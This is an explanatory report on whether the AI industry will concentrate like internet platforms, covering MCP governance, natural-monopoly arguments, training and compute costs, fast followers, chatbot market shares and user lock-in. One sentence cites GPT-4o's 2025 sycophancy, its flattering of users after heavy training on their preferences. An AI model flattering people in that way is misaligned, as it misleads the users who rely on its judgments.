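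The closest thing to such a standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. It gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data. For example, the owner of a calendar sets up a small program called an MCP server, which lists what the calendar can do. An assistant reads the list, the model picks an action such as adding a meeting, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred tools could take a thousand separate connectors without a standard, but it takes only 110 implementations if each assistant and each tool implements MCP once.

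ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By July 2026, its main software kits were getting nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Download counts include automated downloads, so they overstate the number of users.

### Who governs MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. According to The Stack, eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's direction and budget. That money doesn't buy control of the protocol, because its existing maintainers would keep full authority over technical decisions, as the Model Context Protocol project (2025) said when it joined.

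Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers who steer the specification, and only they can propose changes to the rules. Such a change also needs the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation entity. No company has a reserved seat, and maintainers hold their positions as individuals, but both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. Delimarsky became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, four months after the donation (Model Context Protocol project, 2026).

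There are checks on the leads, mostly from large companies watching one another. The Core Maintainers include employees of Microsoft and Google, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026), and of OpenAI and Amazon, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). The license also lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately. If the leads changed MCP to favor Anthropic's products, OpenAI and Google could keep the old version going, and most tool owners would probably follow them. An individual user or small developer could legally do the same but would have trouble getting anyone to join.

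So MCP is free to use and fairly hard for one company to capture. It does less to make model suppliers interchangeable, because it standardizes how a model connects to its tools but leaves each company to control access to its own model. One feature, sampling, helped somewhat by letting a tool use whatever model the user's assistant was running. Obot's *MCP Is Growing Up* reports that the July 2026 specification began phasing out sampling in favor of direct connections to model companies' APIs. Wheeler considers those APIs a bottleneck.

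MCP still makes it easier to switch AI providers, since a calendar that works with ChatGPT can also work with Claude or with a model on the user's own workstation. But it doesn't require a company to hand over what its assistant remembers about a user, and it doesn't provide a model to switch to. A hobbyist's website runs on the same TCP/IP as Facebook, so someone who left Facebook for their own site never had to use worse protocols. An open-weight model, however, falls behind the closed ones unless somebody keeps paying to train its successors.

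## The case that AI will stay more competitive than internet platforms

Someone has to pay for each new generation of models, whether open-weight or closed. If each generation costs more than the last, the market may have room for only one or two developers. The law professor Tejas Narechania raised this possibility in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), arguing that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly those with very high development costs and strong network effects. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the models behind today's chatbots. They expect "only one or a few" models to emerge in at least some fields, such as text or image generation, which they usually call an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration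 Implications of Foundation Models*, made the stronger claim that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that cheaper rivals catch up with the leaders within months, and that companies no longer need masses of user data to improve their models. They add that a little market power is useful because it pays for innovation. If they are right, the forces that consolidated search and social networking also exist in AI but are too weak to consolidate it.

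### When one firm is cheaper than two

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs. Let *C*(*Q*) be the cost of producing a quantity *Q*. The market is a natural monopoly if

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

for every pair of positive quantities that adds up to no more than buyers want. In other words, one firm can always make the whole amount more cheaply than two firms can make it in parts.

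A high fixed cost does not guarantee that one firm can supply a market at a lower cost than several. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ping-pong ball factory that costs $10 million to build and can make 100 million balls a year, where each ball costs another cent to make. If the world buys 80 million balls, one factory can supply them for $10.8 million, while two firms with a factory each would spend $20.8 million. The second firm would also lose money by entering, because competition would push the price toward one cent and neither firm would recover the cost of its factory. But if the world buys 300 million balls, it needs three factories, and the total cost is the same whether one firm owns them or three do.

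A trained model has no such capacity limit, because its owner can copy it onto more chips without training it again. If training costs *F* and each answer costs *c*, one firm can supply *Q* answers for *F* + *cQ*, while two firms that each train a model would together pay 2*F* + *cQ*, so the inequality holds at every quantity. By the strict definition, a market for one standard AI model is a natural monopoly, and the factory example doesn't disprove this.

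Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that the fixed cost of training is small compared with total demand. They cite estimates of about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion to run ChatGPT for its 900 million users, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those rough figures, a rival with half of ChatGPT's traffic would pay $1 billion for training and $2.5 billion for inference, so its cost per answer would be about 17% higher than OpenAI's. If inference were free, as copying ordinary software nearly is, the rival's cost per answer would be twice OpenAI's.

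This is a real difference from the internet platforms. A company can survive a 17% handicap if some customers prefer its product, and Goldstein and Salib note that some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's. Hovenkamp pointed out that search engines had less room to differ. But an AI company with only a tenth of its rival's traffic would pay two and a half times as much per answer. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) also warns that the number of companies a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast," though growth in the market offsets this.

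A new competitor also has to consider what it can recover if it fails. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* traces this point to the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig, who distinguished fixed costs from sunk ones. An airline can try a new route and move its planes elsewhere if it fails, so even a monopolist on that route has a reason to keep fares down. A failed AI developer can resell its chips but can't recover the computing time it has used.

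### The record of entry

So far, new companies have kept entering. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, and Goldstein and Salib count xAI as another newcomer that has had a plausible claim to the best model. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged developers $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of text sent to its o3 model. In August 2025 it charged $1.25 for the same amount sent to the more capable GPT-5.

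In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The number of model developers that had appeared there rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the new ones release open-weight models, and the number of developers with closed models had stayed at ten since April. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year, but leaders probably change more often on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because its customers are mostly startups and the service is designed to make switching easy.

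Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that AI inference became less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. A monopoly scores 10,000, so this is roughly a change from two equal companies to five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, but the top four companies together still had 81%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but 2,086 is above 1,800, the threshold US antitrust agencies adopted in 2023 for a highly concentrated market.

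Du also finds that prices for cheap models halve every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models show almost no trend. Part of that contrast arises because flagships are defined as models priced above $5 per million tokens, so a leading model that gets cheaper can drop out of the group instead of lowering its average. GPT-5, at $1.25, would count as mid-range.

The record is therefore evidence against monopoly but not against oligopoly. Goldstein and Salib themselves count roughly four companies at the frontier, and Narechania now speaks of a natural monopoly or a "natural oligopoly," according to the interview notes *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*.

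### Why followers can keep up

Goldstein and Salib expect the frontier companies to face steady pressure from fast followers, firms that soon match the leaders' earlier products at lower cost. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek beat that rate. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and by late 2024 DeepSeek had trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it.

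The other reason is that a model's prediction error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by about the same small percentage. OpenAI researchers measured an exponent of roughly 0.05 in 2020. At that exponent, a company that uses a tenth of the leader's computation would have an error only 12% higher, and halving the error would take about a million times as much computation.

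Goldstein and Salib illustrate the effect on a natural monopoly by imagining a 19th-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. Three years after the first company opens its line, a second company could build a parallel line for less than a twentieth of the price and compete on fares. They accept that the second line would be wasteful, since the first could carry everyone, but the waste would soon be too small to matter. So an industry can meet the definition of a natural monopoly and still be competitive.

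The railway comparison leaves out that AI leaders keep developing new capabilities, whereas a railway's destination is fixed. By the time a follower can match last year's leading model, the leader is selling one that can do work the follower's can't.

### Whether an older model competes for the best work

Much of today's work doesn't need the newest model. Demirer and colleagues found that people on OpenRouter mostly use much weaker models for role-play and translation, so developers behind the frontier can compete directly for that work. But programming, which accounts for nearly half of recent use, relies on models close to the frontier. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet they handle under 30% of the tokens. If they handled 30% at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would account for about 4% of spending.

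Timing also favors the leaders. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that demand for an improved model levels off within a few weeks of its release, and that the top model on OpenRouter usually loses its place within a few months. A follower that arrives six months late competes with a product many customers have already replaced. Buyers are also moving to more capable models. The capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a later version of the OpenRouter study quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

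*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model that predicts a similar division. Low-value users switch to the cheap open model, high-value users stay with premium ones, and the closed developer cuts prices for those in between. Followers can therefore limit what a leader charges for ordinary work, but competition for the most valuable work has to come mostly from other leaders. If one of those leaders dropped out, a follower that is always six months behind could not fully replace it.

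Goldstein and Salib's power law can make the follower's disadvantage look smaller than it is, because it describes prediction error, while customers pay for finished work. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of these tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37%, so one percentage point nearly triples the usable work. The same difference might be worth nothing for translating a menu. Demirer and colleagues warn that a point on a benchmark index may not be worth the same everywhere on the scale, so a small gap in scores is weak evidence of a small gap in value.

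### Learning without users

Narechania's argument also relies on data feedback, which he thinks could give the first application on the market a lasting lead. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning in virtual environments that their engineers build. A model makes many attempts at hard problems with checkable answers, for example in mathematics, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely. A company needs good problems and a reliable way to score the attempts, and it can create both before it has any customers. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise calls the fear of monopoly through data overstated.

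Too much user data can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib cite the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, which they take as a sign that the company had trained too heavily on what users liked.

Narechania and Sitaraman also mention reinforcement learning, but they think it can strengthen the first company on the market, since a model in use can learn from its customers. The disagreement is about where the training problems will come from. Engineers can generate endless math problems, but it is harder to build a training environment for work that nobody can check quickly. Goldstein and Salib consider a model that learns an electrician's job by watching over video and telling a person what to do. They suspect this person would be closer to a paid teacher than a customer. If so, data would still be expensive, but a company could buy it without already having many users.

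Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, which doesn't depend on users, so the reply about user data doesn't address it. In their account, a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next one, which keeps widening its lead and could end in "a large monopoly." Azoulay and colleagues' work suggests that leaks and job changes may slow this loop, but a company can also keep its strongest model for internal use, which would lengthen the followers' six-month delay.

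### Who pays for the frontier

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that some concentration would do much harm. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for their theory of growth through innovation. Companies innovate most under moderate competition, because they have little reason to develop something that rivals can copy the next day and little reason to improve if they have no rivals. Governments therefore grant inventors patents, which are temporary monopolies. Goldstein and Salib think AI leaders may get a similar temporary advantage without patents, earning high profits for a few months before followers compete them away. They would therefore leave the industry's structure alone for now, and they particularly oppose regulating its prices like a utility's.

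This argument suggests that concentration might be tolerable, but it gives no reason to think AI will stay competitive. It also conflicts somewhat with the claim that followers catch up quickly. A developer with a six-month lead would have to earn about $170 million a month, after paying for inference, to recover the cost of a $1 billion training run, or $1.7 billion a month for a $10 billion run. As training gets more expensive, developers need leads that last longer or earn more, and either requires more market power. Investors can cover the shortfall for a while, but if they stop, there will be no leading developer for the others to catch up with.

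The argument also focuses on innovation by model developers. Narechania and Sitaraman worry more about the companies that build applications, which depend on suppliers that may also compete with them.

### Chips and cloud computing

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They say those markets mostly predate modern AI and that the effects of owning several layers are hard to predict. For example, Google's own AI chips strengthen Google but also challenge Nvidia. They accept that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated than models. Sitaraman, in the LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, treats chips, cloud, models and applications as a single supply chain.

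Some parts of the AI chip supply chain depend heavily on a single company. Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 estimates that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the AI chip market. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips Nvidia designs, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the smallest chips.

Leaving these layers out is a serious omission in a forecast about power, because followers need chips too, though it is reasonable if we only want to know whether a second company can afford to train a model. Doubling the price of computation would cancel eight months of the savings that Goldstein and Salib rely on. A supplier can also decide whom to serve first. During a chip shortage, TSMC gave Apple priority over makers of networking and PC chips, and Apple reportedly took all of TSMC's capacity for the most advanced chips at the time. Open-weight models don't remove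 this dependence, since a developer who wants to run one for millions of people may still have to rent computing power from a dominant cloud company. Competition among model developers could even shift profits to their suppliers, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company at another layer might capture the gains.

### Power without monopoly profits

Goldstein and Salib describe a hypothetical competitive AI industry in 2045. The world economy has grown about 10% a year to $672 trillion, and four AI companies have automated roughly 6% of it. Each has annual revenue of $10 trillion, about 15 times that of Walmart or Amazon today. Competition keeps their profit margins near 1%, like those of US grocery stores, so each makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits are now. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful."

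The four companies' power would come from the work they do for everyone else. A hospital could switch from one company's AI to another's, but it would need at least one of the four. If they all adopted the same policy, or one government could give orders to all of them, the hospital would have no alternative.

A forecast based only on market share would miss this. Four equal companies would score 2,500 on the index that Du uses, not far above the level in early 2026, and their 1% margins would look like healthy competition. To forecast power, we would also need to know how long customers could manage without AI and who could give instructions to all of its suppliers. Market share can also overstate power. A company that sold 90% of the world's AI-written greeting cards would have a near-monopoly but very little power.

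## The cost of entry: launching a website and training a frontier model

The most common objection to using the internet as a precedent for AI is that almost anyone could afford to start a web company, while hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model. If that's true, the web had many more early entrants than AI will ever have, and we may learn little about AI from the web's history. The objection is mostly right about frontier models but weaker for other layers of AI, partly because "the cost of AI" can mean the cost of the final training run, the research behind it, or the computing used to answer users' questions, and these can differ by billions of dollars.

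### What three web companies started with

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook from a Harvard dormitory in February 2004 on a rented server that cost $85 a month, according to David Kirkpatrick's *The Facebook Effect* (2010). Google's founders started the company in 1998 with a $100,000 check from Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. According to Amazon's 1997 prospectus, Jeff Bezos paid $10,000 for his first shares in 1994, and his parents invested about $245,000 the following year.

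All three companies spent large sums later, after they had users. Facebook opened the first data center of its own in 2011. According to its prospectus, it spent $606 million on property and equipment that year and had 845 million monthly users at the end of it. Google's capital spending reached $1.9 billion in 2006, eight years after the company was founded, and its operations brought in nearly twice that much cash. Amazon's big expense was warehouses, and it lost about $3 billion before its first profitable year, 2003.

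These are three survivors, so they don't tell us what a typical web startup needed in order to grow large. They do show that a small sum could put a competitive product in front of the public. (Google's $100,000 is a little misleading, because Stanford and public grants had already supported much of the research.)

AI research was once cheap too. In 2017 Google's researchers trained the larger version of the original transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. Comparing a website from 1998 with a model from 2026 therefore means comparing the start of one industry with the middle of another. Students couldn't build a rival to today's Google search in a dormitory either. But the first transformer translated sentences, and the public wouldn't have signed up to use it. By the time language models could attract millions of users, training one already cost millions of dollars. A company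 that trains its own frontier model therefore has to pay for scale before the model has users, whereas web companies could wait until they had found theirs.

### Training, research and serving

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three model developers. It used press reports for Anthropic, and the documents the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public in January 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

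| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other expenses | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Serving users is expensive, but it isn't much of a barrier to entry because a company with no customers doesn't pay for it. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on it for each dollar of revenue. A company building a frontier model has to pay for research and training before it can serve anyone, whereas a web company could start with little more than a server. Z.ai spent about 20 times as much on research and training as on serving users.

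The table combines the final training runs with the research behind them. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave some idea of how small the final runs can be. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

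Renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run gets 40% of that speed in practice, it needs about 69 million hours of chip time, at $2 to $3 an hour. Newer chips may do the same work for less, and a company renting at short notice may pay more.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes Anthropic's clarification that this price covers both pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

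Even so, final runs seem to account for a small part of what Anthropic spends on computing. A $210 million run would be about 5% of what it spent on research and training in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic probably had chips equivalent to at least a million H100s at the end of that year. If all these chips could be used for one run at 40% efficiency, they would finish 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

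Much of the rest goes on finding out what works. Researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code and run a trial, and most of this has to happen before anyone risks a full run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

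Under this formula, a company with the same researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research computing would progress about 35% as fast. The exponents are one modeler's choice, so the 35% is only an illustration. The formula still helps explain why Kaplan can call computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research while reporting fairly small training runs.

A newcomer can save some of this money by learning from what the leaders have already tried, but how much depends on what the leaders reveal. They usually keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it's right, a competitor would need more than 10²⁶ operations to match one of its models, or would have to work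 out Anthropic's methods for itself.

### Who pays for the data centers

A data center that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The big cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI put worldwide spending on chips and data centers near $1 trillion a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. In 2006, Google spent only about half of its operating cash flow on data centers.

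OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their computing, as Facebook rented its first server, so not all of this should be added to the cost of entering the model business. Renting replaces a huge upfront payment with a running cost and lets a developer start without owning any buildings.

The terms for renting computing are harder on a newcomer than they were in 2004. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on a charge for matching donations and on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice. Anthropic told investors that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under contracts lasting several years. It has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all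 for computing and infrastructure. A startup with no revenue can't make commitments on that scale, so it may have to pay the higher price or persuade an investor to back its commitments.

A newcomer would also have to compete with the leading developers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so others still had plenty. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early part of 2026. If the two companies together started with 20% of the world's supply and quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled, they would have more than 80% in five years.

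OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to press reports summarized by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. After inflation, that loss is nearly four times what Amazon lost in all the years before its first profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic, by contrast, made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and, excluding stock-based pay and a donation charge, was also profitable in the third.

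That is good for Anthropic's investors and probably bad for newcomers. A leader whose customers nearly cover its costs can pay for research out of revenue, while a newcomer has to raise the same money from investors before it has anything to sell. Google had this advantage over new search engines once its advertising business was profitable, but a newcomer in AI needs much more money to build a first version of its product.

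### What it costs to catch up

A newcomer could instead try to match a model that the leader has already released, as Goldstein and Salib's fast followers do. Matching a model gets cheaper as the amount of computing needed for a given capability falls. People usually call this decline algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI considers the name a bit of a misnomer because better data also contributes.

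*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent estimate of how fast training methods are improving. The researchers placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then compared Meta's Llama models within each of three generations. Models of one generation share a training recipe but differ in how much computing was used to train them, so the comparison shows how much extra computing improves capability. When leading models improved by more than their extra computing could explain, the researchers credited the difference to better methods.

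In symbols, they assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computing *F* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* is the gain from extra computing and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six.

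Suppose, then, that a leader trains a model today for $1 billion. After *t* years, a follower could match it for

$1 billion ÷ 6^*t*

which is $408 million after six months, $167 million after a year and $28 million after two years.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year, largely because the three Llama generations gave such different values of *k*. Older estimates were lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used threefold, which is close to the rate that Goldstein and Salib cited. The follower's bill changes a great deal with the rate:

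| Yearly gain in efficiency | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Threefold | $577 million | $333 million | $111 million |
| Sixfold | $408 million | $167 million | $28 million |
| Fiftyfold | $141 million | $20 million | $400,000 |

The example also holds the price of computing constant. Historically, a dollar has bought about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with the sixfold gain, that would lower the bill after one year from $167 million to $128 million. If rental prices instead rose by 30% over the year, as they did in early 2026, the bill would be $217 million. Either change would affect the bill less than the uncertainty about efficiency does.

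The assumption that methods spread freely matters more. If the leader's improvements stay secret for a year, the follower's cost is still $1 billion after one year and falls to $167 million only after two. The example also leaves out the cost of research and of serving the model. A follower that spends $167 million on its final training run may spend several times as much learning how to do it, though still much less than the leader did.

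Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one can be a cheaper way to catch up. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way. A developer may also be able to skip pretraining by starting from someone else's open-weight model. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. If most of such a gain comes from later training, the developer can improve the open-weight model without paying for pretraining.

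### When the leader's budget keeps rising

The leader also keeps training new models on a growing budget. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

Suppose the cost of the leader's training runs grows at Anthropic's rate, from $1 billion today to $4 billion in a year and $16 billion in two. A follower willing to stay six months behind pays roughly a fifth of what the leader is paying now, because the leader's run cost half as much six months ago and methods have since become about 2.4 times as efficient. A follower one year behind pays only about 4%.

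The shares stay the same from year to year, but the dollar amounts rise. Staying six months behind the leader costs about $200 million per training run today and would cost $3.3 billion in two years. A follower that kept its budget fixed at $1 billion would start level with the leader and fall about five months further behind every year. So the cost of reaching a given capability can fall sixfold a year while the cost of keeping pace with the leader rises fourfold.

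Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to doubt that training runs are growing this fast. You's figures cover all of Anthropic's spending on computing, including research and serving, and the company has advanced the frontier with some fairly modest runs. If the leader's runs stayed at $1 billion, a follower could stay six months behind indefinitely by spending $408 million a run, provided the leader's methods became known. The leader's advantage would then come mostly from its research.

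A newcomer can raise money from investors for a few large training runs, but to find new methods as fast as Anthropic does, it also needs experienced people and a great deal of computing, year after year. It is hard to say whether the training runs or the research is the higher barrier, because a rival might copy in an afternoon a method that took the leader a year to discover, or might never hear of it.

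### Where the contrast with the web holds

The objection holds for frontier models. Anthropic's computing for research and training in 2025 cost 41,000 times as much as Bechtolsheim's check, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Being a follower is much cheaper, and a well-funded startup can afford it, but a hobbyist can't come close. MiniMax and Z.ai each had expenses of more than $300 million in less than a year, with little revenue to cover them.

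The gap in entry costs between launching a website and training a frontier model doesn't extend to AI applications. A startup that wants to offer a tutor for chemistry students can rent a model through an API and pay only for what its customers use. At the $1.25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for text sent to GPT-5 in 2025, a hundred early users who each sent a million tokens a month would cost $125 a month, not counting the charge for the model's answers. Facebook's first server cost roughly as much, at $85 a month, or about $150 in today's money.

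But they grow differently. Web companies could give their product away for years while they looked for a way to make money. With a million users, the chemistry tutor would owe its supplier $1.25 million a month before the cost of any answers. It would probably have to charge early, use a cheaper model or find investors willing to cover the bill. It would also depend on a supplier that might launch a competing tutor, a risk Facebook didn't face from the company that rented it a server.

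On cost, the internet precedent fits AI applications fairly well and frontier models poorly, but the poor fit gives little reason to expect AI to stay dispersed. A few companies took over much of the web even though starting a web company was cheap, so entry costs can't explain that consolidation. The high cost of entry for frontier models would add to whatever caused it. For applications, which are also cheap to start, the web's history suggests that many new companies will appear, but that this alone won't stop a few of them from ending up with most of the users.

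## What keeps users with one AI supplier

Chatbots mostly lack the network effect that keeps people on Facebook, so AI would consolidate as social networks did only if something else kept users with one supplier. That could be the data users generate, the history an assistant stores about them, software that developers have built around one model, an assistant that comes with the phone, or an agent that has learned how a business works.

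### The risk of tipping

A market tips when one firm's lead starts to reinforce itself, so that customers keep moving to it until few rivals remain. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, asked whether this could happen in AI. It wasn't happening when they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead in 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had passed the original version on a public leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings with a formula from chess:

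P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is A's lead in points. OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Google's had 1,303, so people would prefer OpenAI's answer only about 55% of the time. With products this similar, the developers competed on price. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models.

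Korinek and Vipra warned that internet platforms had gone through a similar phase. Many companies entered and lost money for years, most gave up, and the survivors collected monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attributed this to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and users' tendency to stay where they are. They found that network effects are much weaker in AI but that the other forces are present, along with a new one, AI that speeds up its maker's own research.

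Since then the ratings have moved closer together. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026), the current name of the leaderboard, had Google's best model at 1,527 points, Meta's at 1,512 and Anthropic's at 1,507. By the formula, Google's model would beat Anthropic's 53% of the time. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. (These votes are about everyday chat, so they could miss larger gaps on difficult work.)

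Market shares have spread out too. Korinek and Vipra used an estimate that OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. For consumers, the longest recent series is in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which compiles estimates of visits to seven chatbot websites from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb.

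| Share of visits | February 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Du used for inference, concentration among the seven sites fell from about 6,040 to about 3,970, which is still more than twice the US threshold for "highly concentrated." The pattern is similar for phone apps. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, put ChatGPT at 46.4% of active users in 2026, its first time below half (Localogy, *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments*, 2026). But ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together account for 89% of the time people spend in AI assistant apps (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*).

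ChatGPT's users mostly aren't leaving. ChatGPT had 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later, while total visits to all seven sites grew by 27%, so the growth went to its rivals. ChatGPT's large user base didn't stop newcomers from finding users of their own, but these figures are weaker evidence of how hard its users would find it to leave.

ChatGPT still accounted for 95% of the people who reached a website from an AI assistant in August 2026, while Gemini accounted for less than 3%, according to *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026). Gemini gets almost half as many visits as ChatGPT, so part of the gap must come from how often each assistant sends people to other sites. A publisher that wants readers from AI assistants therefore depends almost entirely on ChatGPT, even though its readers can choose among several assistants.

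### Data, memory and defaults

User data is the force that AI most obviously shares with search. Korinek and Vipra call the feedback loop from user data "material" but say that such data isn't the main source of improvement in models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed in 2024 that such a loop can favor the firm that is behind if extra data soon becomes less useful. For example, if quality rises with the logarithm of the number of conversations a company has learned from, ten million more would help a company with 100 million almost ten times as much as a company with a billion.

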